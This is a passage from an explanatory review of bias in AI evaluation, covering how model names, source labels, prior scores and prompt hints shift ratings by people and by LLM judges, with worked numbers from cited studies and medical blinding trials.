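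Replacing the AI judge with an equally accurate but stricter one can lower the acceptance rate. Suppose the old judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the new one has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If half the jobs are good, both judges are right 80% of the time, but the acceptance rate drops from 60% to 40%.

How an evaluator combines or processes verdicts can also change the results. Letting a weak judge debate a stronger one raised its accuracy on LLMBar by up to 31.7 percentage points. But when the software could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened, so Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from the debate. They ask evaluators to keep the raw replies and report how many verdicts the software could read, what it did with the rest, and how often reversing the order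 of the answers changed the verdict. Even the newest MiniMax changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

An evaluator who replaces the judge may not need new human labels. The labels belong to the outputs, so the evaluator can run the new judge on the same labelled sample and calculate a new correction. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) also reuses labels to detect unannounced changes to a judge, by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Because the answers and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the gap between judge and human scores must come from the judge.

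Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge. It identified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, and correctly identified a stricter scoring prompt as the cause in 110 of 120. An evaluator who checks for a change after every new score has many chances of a false alarm. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated in this way, gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's test limits the total risk of a false alarm however often the evaluator checks.

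A fixed set would not have revealed the problem with the freelance judge, because the judge had not changed and would have kept giving the earlier models' work the same scores. Only human verdicts on the newer models' work could show that the judge was accepting too much of it.

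## Raters told which model they are rating

Most people who rate a model know which one they are using and have usually heard something about it. If they give a newer model a 7 and an older one a 5, the gap may come from the models' outputs, the raters' expectations, or both. Correcting the scores with human labels does not help if the labelers also knew the models' names.

### Separating behaviour from expectation

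A simple model of such a rating is:

score = a + b × behaviour + c × expectation

Behaviour is 0 for the older model and 1 for the newer one. Expectation is coded the same way, but by which model the rater believes they are rating. So b is the number of points the newer model's behaviour adds to the rating, and c is the number its name and reputation add.

In a *crossed design*, the experimenter varies the two independently. Some raters use the older model under the newer one's name, and others the reverse. With a = 5, b = 0.5 and c = 1.5, the average scores would be:

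| | Described as the older model | Described as the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Newer model | 5.5 | 7.0 |

The difference between the cells in a column is b, and the difference between the cells in a row is c. Ordinary ratings fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells, because people usually know which model they are using. Those two cells differ by 2 points, which is b + c, but their averages would be the same if b were 2 and c were 0. The other two cells are needed to separate b from c. If only behaviour counted, the older model would get a 5.0 under either name.

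Blinding removes c, which is enough for most evaluations. Crossing takes more work and usually means deceiving the raters, but it measures c, and evaluators need some idea of c to interpret unblinded ratings. Crossing can also show whether c depends on the behaviour (an *interaction*). For example, a famous name might raise the rating of a vague answer more than that of a plainly wrong one.

### 162 people and six models

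Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran an experiment with three GPT models and three Claude models. Within each family, they paired every real model with every description, which made 18 combinations with nine people in each. A participant might read a page about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5. The page gave the model's name, its release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the scores.

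Participants then did three tasks with the model. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases. They rated the model before and after. These are the average ratings before anyone had used it:

| Description | Perceived intelligence (1–7) | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real model | 5.46 | 4.21 |
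| Accurate | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Worse than the real model | 4.79 | 3.96 |

At this point the participants were rating the page, so the gap of 0.67 points in perceived intelligence mainly shows that they had read and believed it. The gap that remained after three tasks matters more. Morabito and colleagues report that people who had read an inflated description lowered their ratings and people who had read an unflattering one raised theirs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, they give neither the groups' average ratings after use nor a test of the remaining gap.

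Even those averages would need careful interpretation, because the groups used different models. A description cannot rank the best model in a family any higher than it is, or the worst any lower. So of the 54 people with an inflated description, 36 used a bottom-tier model and 18 a middle one, while 36 of the 54 with an unflattering description used a top-tier model. If the first group still gave higher ratings at the end, as the paper implies, then expectation affected the ratings more than the real difference in capability did. If the ratings had become equal, b and c might have cancelled out. A regression of the final ratings on the real model and the described model would estimate both b and c.

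The same imbalance affects the paper's findings about how people worked. In the letters task, people given an inflated description of their model sent more and shorter messages, while people given an unflattering one built on the model's suggestions more often. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions. Another possible explanation is that people with weaker models had to ask again more often.

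### Did the description change the work?

The analysis of output quality does account for the real model. GPT-5 scored everyone's finished work, and scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the real model (p = 0.0006). The effect of the description was 0.14 and not significant (p = 0.28).

The first figure includes some of the second, because a better real model with the same "oversold" value also has a better description. If each step has the same effect, the estimates become about 0.35 per step for the real model and 0.11 for the described one. The margin on the latter runs from about −0.09 to +0.32, so the experiment shows that the real model mattered but doesn't rule out a moderate effect of the description.

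The quality scores also have problems. To check GPT-5's scores, three people rated a sample of the work without knowing the model or the description. Morabito and colleagues say that GPT-5's scores agreed with theirs as well as theirs agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.301 and 0.298. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is GPT-5's correlation with the average of three people and the second is one person's correlation with another. By the averaging formula used for the Indian-language judges, GPT-5's correlation with a single person would be only about 0.22. For the job message and the letters task, the only two tasks where the real model made a significant difference, it would be 0.12 and 0.11, less than half the human figures of 0.28 and 0.23.

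GPT-5 was also one of the six models tested. *Self-preference*, a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs, may therefore have raised the scores for work done with it. The researchers adjusted for favouritism towards the GPT family as a whole and their results did not change, but this check would not detect a preference for GPT-5 over GPT-3.5.

Noisy quality scores weaken the paper's broadest claim, that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model. The main evidence is that changes in people's ratings were related to whether the model had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 for the two ratings) but not to the quality of the work (−0.01 and 0.11). With quality scores this noisy, the second relationship would look weak even if quality mattered a good deal. Whether a model meets expectations also depends partly on how well it performs,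 so the first pair of coefficients reflects more than the sales pitch.

The paper does not correct its p-values for the number of tests. Its safeguard is that the main effects appear in both ratings, but the same people gave both in the same session. If each p-value is multiplied by six, a strict correction for the six comparisons of first impressions, the largest gap in perceived intelligence is still convincing (p rises from 0.0009 to 0.005), but the corresponding gap in usefulness is not (p rises from 0.029 to 0.17).

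### What this means for leaderboards

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, citing Chatbot Arena as an example of user-preference data that partly measures expectations. But Chatbot Arena, the voting site that Zheng and colleagues described in 2023, has no landing page for voters and shows them two answers from unnamed models, revealing the names only after the vote. Voters' general expectations of AI apply to both answers, so they mostly cancel out of the comparison.

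Participants knew the model's name in every condition of the experiment, so it cannot show how much expectations still influence anonymous votes. They probably have some influence, because a regular user may recognise a model from its style or phrases it often uses. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge this limit of anonymity, and recommend hiding identities or measuring expectations whenever an evaluation relies on users. Their results apply more directly to ratings that people give inside a named product, such as in a satisfaction survey.

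### Judge models and the name on the text

Crossed experiments are much easier to run on judge models, because the researcher can attach any label to any text and ask again. Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a large one at the University of Zurich, reported in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same four then rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100% under ten conditions, giving 192,000 assessments. The statement either had no source or was attributed to a person, a person from a particular country, an unnamed language model or one of the four models.

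With no source, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every pairing of judge and writer. These are the changes, in percentage points, when a source appeared:

| Judge | "A person from China", international politics | "An LLM", all topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 | −0.5 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.6 |

Most labels had little effect on agreement, but a few had a large one. The Chinese label lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points over all topics and had no visible effect on environmental topics. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the published version, mentions a drop of up to 75% on subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty. This may be compatible with the 24.4-point drop in the table, which averages Taiwan with the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. DeepSeek's agreement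 fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on Gaza. If the three subjects count equally, its agreement on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51 points from an unlabelled average of about 79, a drop of nearly two thirds.

DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the statement did not fit the American system. Germani and Spitale suggest that the judges compared each statement with the view they associated with its author. If so, the label changed the judges' task to rating how typical the statement was of its supposed author.

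The small penalty for AI authorship is less clear than the table suggests. The three judges that gave lower ratings to text labeled as from "an LLM" also gave slightly lower ratings to text labeled as from "a person" than to unlabeled text. Part of the drop may therefore come from having any label, so labels should be compared with each other as well as with no label. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison and found that people and judge models both trusted the same information more when it was labeled as human-written. The paper warns that training models on human preferences may pass this bias on to them.

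### Swapping the names of three models

Labels that name a particular AI model can have a much larger effect. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then picked the best post for each title and rated all 30 posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this without labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels.

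The clearest way to read the results is to follow one judge's votes for its own posts, where only the label changes:

| Judge | Votes for its own posts, no labels | The same posts, labelled "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% |
| Claude | 46.7% | 18.5% |

Labeling posts "Gemini" lowered their share of each judge's votes by 24 to 34 percentage points, even when Gemini was the judge and the label was true. When the same Gemini posts were labeled "Claude", their share of Gemini's votes rose to 51.4%. Claude gave 60.0% of its votes to its own posts when they were correctly labeled.

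Choosing a winner exaggerates such effects. If two posts are about equally good, a small bias from the label can decide the vote, and each vote one post gains is lost by another. The judges' numeric ratings moved in the same directions by at most 12 points out of 100, mostly for informativeness. The direction of these shifts matters more than their exact size, because the paper used only ten posts from each model and gives no margins of error.

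In one false-label condition in Saraf and colleagues' study, Gemini voted mostly for posts labelled "Claude", and Claude voted mostly for posts labelled "ChatGPT". In both cases the judge had written the posts itself. These results contradict the paper's statement that judges in that condition favoured posts they believed to be their own. When posts carried their real names, it is impossible to tell whether Claude's 60.0% comes from favouring itself or from the high standing its name had with all three judges.

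### "Your own" and "another language model"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by labeling the work only as the judge's own or another language model's, without naming the model. They also removed writing style by having each of ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences instead of writing text. Ten models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

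For each judge, the researchers paired sets of its own with sets by other models that it had scored almost the same when there were no labels. They then showed every set under both labels. The average scores form a complete two-by-two table:

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own set | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's set | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Their regression adds an interaction term to the equation above and adjusts for each judge's strictness and each set's quality. The label's effect was +0.43 points. The effects of the true source (+0.02) and the interaction (−0.01) were indistinguishable from zero. The true source had almost no effect because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already scored alike. This confirms that the comparison was fair, but does not mean that quality has no effect on scores.

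All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, by 0.19 to 0.65 points. Compared with their scores for unlabelled sets, they scored "own" work 0.15 points higher on average and "other" work 0.28 points lower, so about two thirds of the gap came from marking others down. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of "other" work.

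The effect was smaller on more ordinary material. When the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. As a share of the scale, the overall effect was about a third as large as for the story elements. Subtracting one fixed amount from every criterion would be a poor correction for the label, because it raised some scores and lowered another.

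In the Zurich study, by contrast, three of the four judges agreed less with statements labelled as their own than with unlabelled ones. The two results are hard to compare because the Zurich judges were older, the labels named the judges themselves, and the judges were stating agreement with an opinion rather than scoring quality. It isn't safe to assume the direction of a label effect without testing the judge on the task at hand. The University of Zurich suggests an easy test, running the same evaluation once with the source shown and once without it.

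### When hiding the name is not enough

A judge might favour its own work even without a label. Chae and colleagues checked the unlabelled scores for this and found that seven of the ten judges scored their own sets higher than other models' sets, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6. But nearly all the judges rated Kimi's sets highly, so favouritism accounts for little of that gap.

Adjusting for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge reduced the judges' average preference for their own work to 0.18 points. Leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores reduced it to 0.003. A judge that gives everything a 6 will appear to favour itself if other judges give its work low scores. An alternative analysis that kept all ten judges found large differences between them, so the average may include some judges that favour their own work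 and others that mark it down.

The experiment also made recognition difficult by design, since the sets contained none of the models' own phrasing. A simple program could still identify which model had chosen a set about half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing. A judge reading ordinary text also has the model's phrasing as evidence.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested whether judges use such clues. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their answers. Each model then judged pairs of unlabelled answers, one right and one wrong, including some pairs with its own answer. The researchers counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

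The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3, chose its own answer over another model's in 73% of such pairs, although its answer was the right one in only 66%. The two weakest models underrated their own answers. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the answer it picked as better correlated with the one it guessed, in a separate test, that it had written (a correlation of 0.63).

Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge worse at recognising the answer and less likely to wrongly prefer it. The same replacements had much less effect when both answers came from other models, and human raters considered the two versions equally good, so a loss of quality does not explain the change. Small changes to the style of code had a similar effect.

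Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words. They expected recognition and self-preference to fall further, but both rose. The two answers now differed only in content, and the judge tended to choose the one it agreed with and to identify that one as its own.

This suggests that the correlation of 0.63 has two sources. A judge may favour a familiar style, and it may also repeat the mistake it made when answering the question. If the right answer is B and the judge originally chose C, it may still prefer C even without names or stylistic clues, because it misreads the passage in the same way. Chae and colleagues cite an analysis by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing the answers.

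Hiding the model's name can remove the name's effect on ratings, and disguising the style can reduce the effect of recognition, but neither helps when the judge cannot answer the question itself. In that case, the evaluator needs a reference answer or a different judge, preferably one that makes different mistakes. Keeping a model from rating its own outputs also addresses the effects of name and recognition, and is simpler than disguising the outputs.

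### Doctors who knew the treatment

Medical researchers have studied raters' expectations for much longer. Some trials allow an unusually direct test because two assessors saw the same patients, and only one assessor knew which treatment each patient had received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients and yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. Most of the outcomes required judgement.

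The totals show two effects at once:

| | Treatment failures, blind assessors | Treatment failures, non-blind assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the new treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control patients | 686 | 563 | −18% |

The non-blind assessors were more lenient towards both groups. If this had lowered both counts by the same proportion, the comparison between the groups would not have changed. But the count dropped further among patients given the new treatment, as one would expect if the assessors hoped or believed that it worked. On average, this extra drop made the treatment's odds ratio look 36% better than it did with blind assessors (confidence interval 4% to 57%).

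Blind and non-blind assessors agreed on about 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would typically have removed the bias. In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group, blind assessors find that treatment failed in 40 treated patients and 50 controls, an odds ratio of (40/60) / (50/50) = 0.67. A non-blind assessor gives the same verdicts except that he counts six of the treated failures as successes. The odds ratio falls by 23%, to (34/66) / (50/50) = 0.52, making the treatment look more effective even though the assessors agree on 97% of patients. Similarly, raters who know which AI model they are rating could mostly agree with blind raters and still be biased, if the disagreements all favour one model.

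Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found the same tendency in scores, such as ratings of wrinkles or of the severity of Parkinson's disease. Over 16 trials with 2,854 patients, non-blind assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). That would be about half a point on a ten-point scale if an evaluator's scores had a standard deviation of 2 points. The bias increased the apparent benefit by 68%, with a very wide confidence interval of 14% to 230%. Non-blind assessors were the more optimistic ones in only 10 of the 16 trials.

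Expectation may not explain all of the difference between blind and unblinded assessments. In some trials the blind assessors worked from photographs while the treating doctor examined the patient in person, so they might have reached different conclusions even without bias. The size of the bias also doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. A treating doctor often has a personal interest in the result, and so is more like a developer rating their own company's model than like an outside evaluator or a judge model.

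Evaluators can use the same method as these trials. If they have a large set of named ratings, they can have other people score a random sample of the same outputs with the names removed, then check whether the gap between two models shrinks. Both groups need to score the same outputs, because a leaderboard that hides names and a survey that shows them differ in their users and questions, just as separate trials differ in their patients, treatments and outcomes. The review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) found almost no difference on average between separate trials with and without blind assessors when it combined objective and subjective outcomes (a ratio of 1.01). *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) found signs of exaggeration in such comparisons, but described the evidence as weaker than that from trials in which both kinds of assessor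 saw the same patients.

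## Raters shown a score before they give one

Hiding a model's name does little good if the rater can see someone else's score for the output. A number people have already seen tends to pull their own estimates toward it, an effect called anchoring bias. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

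A simple model of an anchored score is:

score = (1 − w) × own judgement + w × number shown

The weight w is 0 for a rater who ignores the number and 1 for a rater who copies it. In the wheel experiment, the numbers shown differed by 55 and the estimates by 20, so w was about 20/55, or 0.36.

Anchoring also makes raters agree more. Suppose five raters would give an output 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but all of them first see an 8. If each rating moves halfway toward the 8, they give 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5. The average rises from 5 to 6.5, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores halves. An evaluator who checked only the agreement between these raters would think the ratings had improved.

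### A random score in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether judge models are open to the same influence. Eight judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, which GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional. Each judge scored each text under three conditions:

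| Condition | Contents of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The task, the text and the rubric |
| Revision | The same, plus a note that the text is a revision |
| Prior score | The same, plus the note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score |

The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99. It was always below the pass mark because the experiment imitated a workflow in which only rejected work is reviewed again. The experiment used four temperature settings and made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

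All three conditions used the same texts, rubrics and judges, and a random number is unrelated to a text's quality. So if a judge's average score differs between the first and third conditions by more than noise, the extra lines in the prompt must have caused the difference.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
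| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

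Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt contained a prior score, although two of the drops were tiny. *Cohen's d*, the change divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, whose scores varied so little that a quarter of a point was a big change. Claude's scores fell by the most points, and its number of passes also fell the most.

The intervals reflect the choice of texts, since the 185,271 scores cover only 20 of them. Claude's interval is wide because the effect on its scores varied a lot from text to text. Code reviews were affected least, with an average drop of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text. Temperature made no clear difference.

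Some texts scored so high at baseline that their scores had little room to rise, but this doesn't explain the whole effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues also looked at the 60 pairings of judge and text with a baseline average between 3.0 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points.

The experiment shows that these judges' scores depend on earlier scores, which is a problem for anyone who counts the second score as separate evidence. But the judges did not necessarily reason badly. They did not know that the prior scores were random, and a rater who receives a genuine earlier score has some reason to use it, since two opinions are usually better than one.

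### A pull or a penalty

The design can't separate the effect of the prior score from that of the attempt number, because both appeared only in the third condition. Kapetanovic and colleagues say separating them would require a prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place. They never showed a prior score above the pass mark, so they couldn't test whether a high one would raise the judges' scores.

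The judges may have moved their scores towards the number they were shown, as people did with the wheel, or they may have marked down any text that had apparently failed before, whatever its earlier score. Under the first explanation, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does, while under the second, both should lower it by the same amount.

The evidence on how seeing a prior score affects ratings is mixed and comes mostly from GPT-4.1. Its ratings of one piece of creative writing averaged 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 when it was told the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it was shown a prior score. The average was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the drop looks like a penalty for having any prior score.

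For one summary, however, the size of the number did matter. Kapetanovic and colleagues used this summary to test two possible remedies, an instruction to assess each criterion step by step and a warning to disregard prior scores and attempt numbers. The slope in the last column is the change in GPT-4.1's score for each extra point of prior score:

| Prompt | Baseline | With a prior score | Change | Slope |
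|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 behaved much as people do. In the simple model of anchoring, the slope is w, which here is 0.267. The prior scores in this test averaged 2.475 and the baseline was 4.245, so the anchoring model predicts a change of 0.267 × (2.475 − 4.245), or −0.47, close to the actual −0.43. On the fitted line, a prior score of 1.0 goes with a new score of about 3.4, and a prior score of 3.9 goes with about 4.2, almost the same as the baseline.

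Neither step-by-step reasoning nor the warning reduced the total change in ratings. Reasoning step by step made GPT-4.1 follow the number more closely. With the warning, ratings no longer varied with the number shown but still dropped by nearly half a point, so the number's effect seems to have become a uniform penalty.

The warning also raised the baseline score by about a quarter of a point. An evaluator who compared the score under the warning (4.043) with the original baseline (4.245) would wrongly conclude that the warning had halved the bias. Any test of a remedy therefore needs a baseline measured with the remedy in place. This test used a single judge and a single summary, so it can't show how well warnings work in general.

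### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip ran a second experiment on 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labeled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. Llama 3 8B, an older model, had classified 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 classified the 222 messages again. Without any earlier label, it corrected 48 of them. When the prompt contained the old, wrong label, it corrected only 25, or 48% fewer. A note that the case was a revision, without a label, made almost no difference.

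The researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the prompt for the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly on its own, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%).

The remedies worked better here than on the summary. With the warning, accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% both with and without the wrong label, and adding the label changed 7 of the 163 right answers to match it. Step-by-step reasoning had no clear benefit when the prompt included the wrong label, but it had a large benefit when GPT-4.1 saw no earlier label, raising the number of corrections among the 222 messages from 48 to 82. With step-by-step reasoning and the wrong label, GPT-4.1 made 50 corrections.

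GPT-4.1 never saw a correct label in this experiment, so the results show only the harm from passing labels on. In the real system, about half of the earlier labels would be right. When GPT-4.1 was shown no labels, it made 52 mistakes on messages that the older model had classified correctly. Showing it the older model's actual labels could prevent up to all of these mistakes and would block about 23 corrections, so overall accuracy might go up. But GPT-4.1 would then be partly repeating the older model, so agreement between them would be poor evidence that a label was right.

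A judge's earlier assessments can also anchor its later ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes an AI model that assessed many criticisms of the same scientific paper in one conversation. It called three similar complaints about one paper significant, with nearly identical reasoning each time, while experts consistently thought them marginal. With another paper, it adopted a mistaken view early on and could not assess later points on their merits. The study recommends assessing each item separately. But similar complaints deserve similar ratings, so only a comparison with separate conversations would show how much of this was anchoring.

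### A judge told what to expect

A prompt can contain the result that the study is supposed to test, which is more damaging than an earlier score. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report finding such a number in their own judge's instructions.

The study was about *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others see, want or think. Nine AI models described short silent animations of two triangles. In some clips the triangles drift at random, in others one chases the other, and in the most demanding clips one seems to coax, mock or deceive the other. Three judge models scored each description from 0 to 5 for how far it attributed intentions to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the clip.

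The researchers then compared the models' averages with published ones from human studies. On the demanding clips, typical adults had averaged 4.3 for intention and autistic adults 2.9. (The researchers use these averages as reference points and not as diagnoses of the models.)

The judges' original prompt included an expected score range for each clip, taken from the same human results. For the demanding clips, the expected intention score was 4 to 5. This made the comparison partly circular, because the study tested whether the models' descriptions would score like those of typical adults, and the judges were given the typical adult scores in advance. A judge that simply followed the prompt would have given every model between 4 and 5 on those clips, whatever the model had written, and the study would have found that AI models attribute intentions just as people do.

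Zhang and colleagues had the same three judges rescore the same descriptions with the same rubric but without the expected range. The average intention score on the demanding clips fell from 2.46 to 2.31. In the simple model of anchoring, with 4.3 as the number shown, the weight w on that number was 0.15 / (4.3 − 2.31), or about 0.08, so the judges had mostly ignored the expected range.

The main conclusion held under both prompts. With both scores taken together, the models were much closer to the autistic adults' averages than to those of typical adults. The finer results were less stable. The number of models that attributed the most intention to the demanding clips, less to the chases and the least to the random movement rose from four to five.

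The hint biased scores upward, towards the typical adults' average, but the models still scored below it. The original scores therefore understated the gap, and removing the hint widened it. If the models had appeared to match typical adults, the hint alone could have produced that result.

This reasoning doesn't cover the clips of chases and random movement, where the study found that the models were close to typical adults. If the hints for those clips also came from typical adults' averages, they favoured that finding. Only the new scores, given without hints, could test it, and they left it unchanged too. Knowing the direction of a bias can partly reassure an evaluator, but scoring again without the hint is a better test and takes little work with judge models.

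The researchers deliberately kept in the prompt the type of clip and a one-sentence summary of what happens in it. A judge needs to know what a clip shows to tell whether a description fits it, and the human raters in the original research also had this information. Knowing that a clip is about coaxing may still create some expectation, but it would do so for both human and AI raters.

### People who see the judge's verdict

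Evaluators often ask people to check a judge model's work, and the easiest way is to show them its verdicts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this check twice in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, once with the verdicts shown and once without. Their judge decided whether a newly published paper had carried out a research idea that an AI model had predicted.

In the first check, an expert labelled 80 pairs of ideas and papers without seeing the judge's output. The expert then read the judge's verdict and reasons wherever the two disagreed, and after reconsidering upheld 36 of the judge's 40 matches (90%). In the second check, eight annotators labelled 340 pairs without ever seeing the judge's output, and they supported 45.6% of its matches.

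Reconsidering only the disagreements favours the judge. Nobody rechecks the agreements, even those that come from luck or a shared mistake, and an expert who reconsiders a disagreement can change the result only by giving way to the judge. Li and colleagues call the 90% figure optimistic and do not use it to measure the judge's accuracy.

The drop from 90% to 45.6% is not a clean measure of anchoring, because the second check also used different annotators and different pairs. These annotators had only brief instructions, while the judge had a detailed rubric with examples. The annotators also hardly agreed with each other (chance-corrected agreement was 0.135), and labels that inconsistent would make even an excellent judge look poor. If the expert had at first supported only 45.6% of the matches, reaching 90% would have meant switching to the judge's answer in about four out of five disagreements.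 That is a lot, so other differences probably explain part of the drop. The expert's first labels would show how much, but the published counts include only the final ones.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) made the comparison under more equal conditions in a larger experiment, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as highlights already on the form.

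| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with people's labels as the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 score measures how well two sets of labels match, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because people had changed theirs. When people saw Llama 3.1 70B's suggestions instead, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

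People took longer with the suggestions, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions also made people more confident. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how many they accepted.

GPT-4's list of suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. Without the list, people found four excerpts in which someone had based a decision about vaccination on data, and with it they found 19.

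It is less clear that people were wrong to accept the suggestions. The task is subjective, and someone choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what a text reveals about its speaker, found such omissions in a set of more than 10,000 human annotations. Annotators were nearly always right when they applied a label, but for many labels they had missed about half of the cases. An AI model caught some of them, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. (These figures cover only items on which people and the model had disagreed, so they exaggerate how much people miss overall.)

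Schroeder and colleagues could have distinguished anchoring from helpful reminders by including some random suggestions, as in the experiment with random prior scores. If people had accepted those too, reminders alone could not have explained why they accepted suggestions. Experts might also resist suggestions better than the online workers did.

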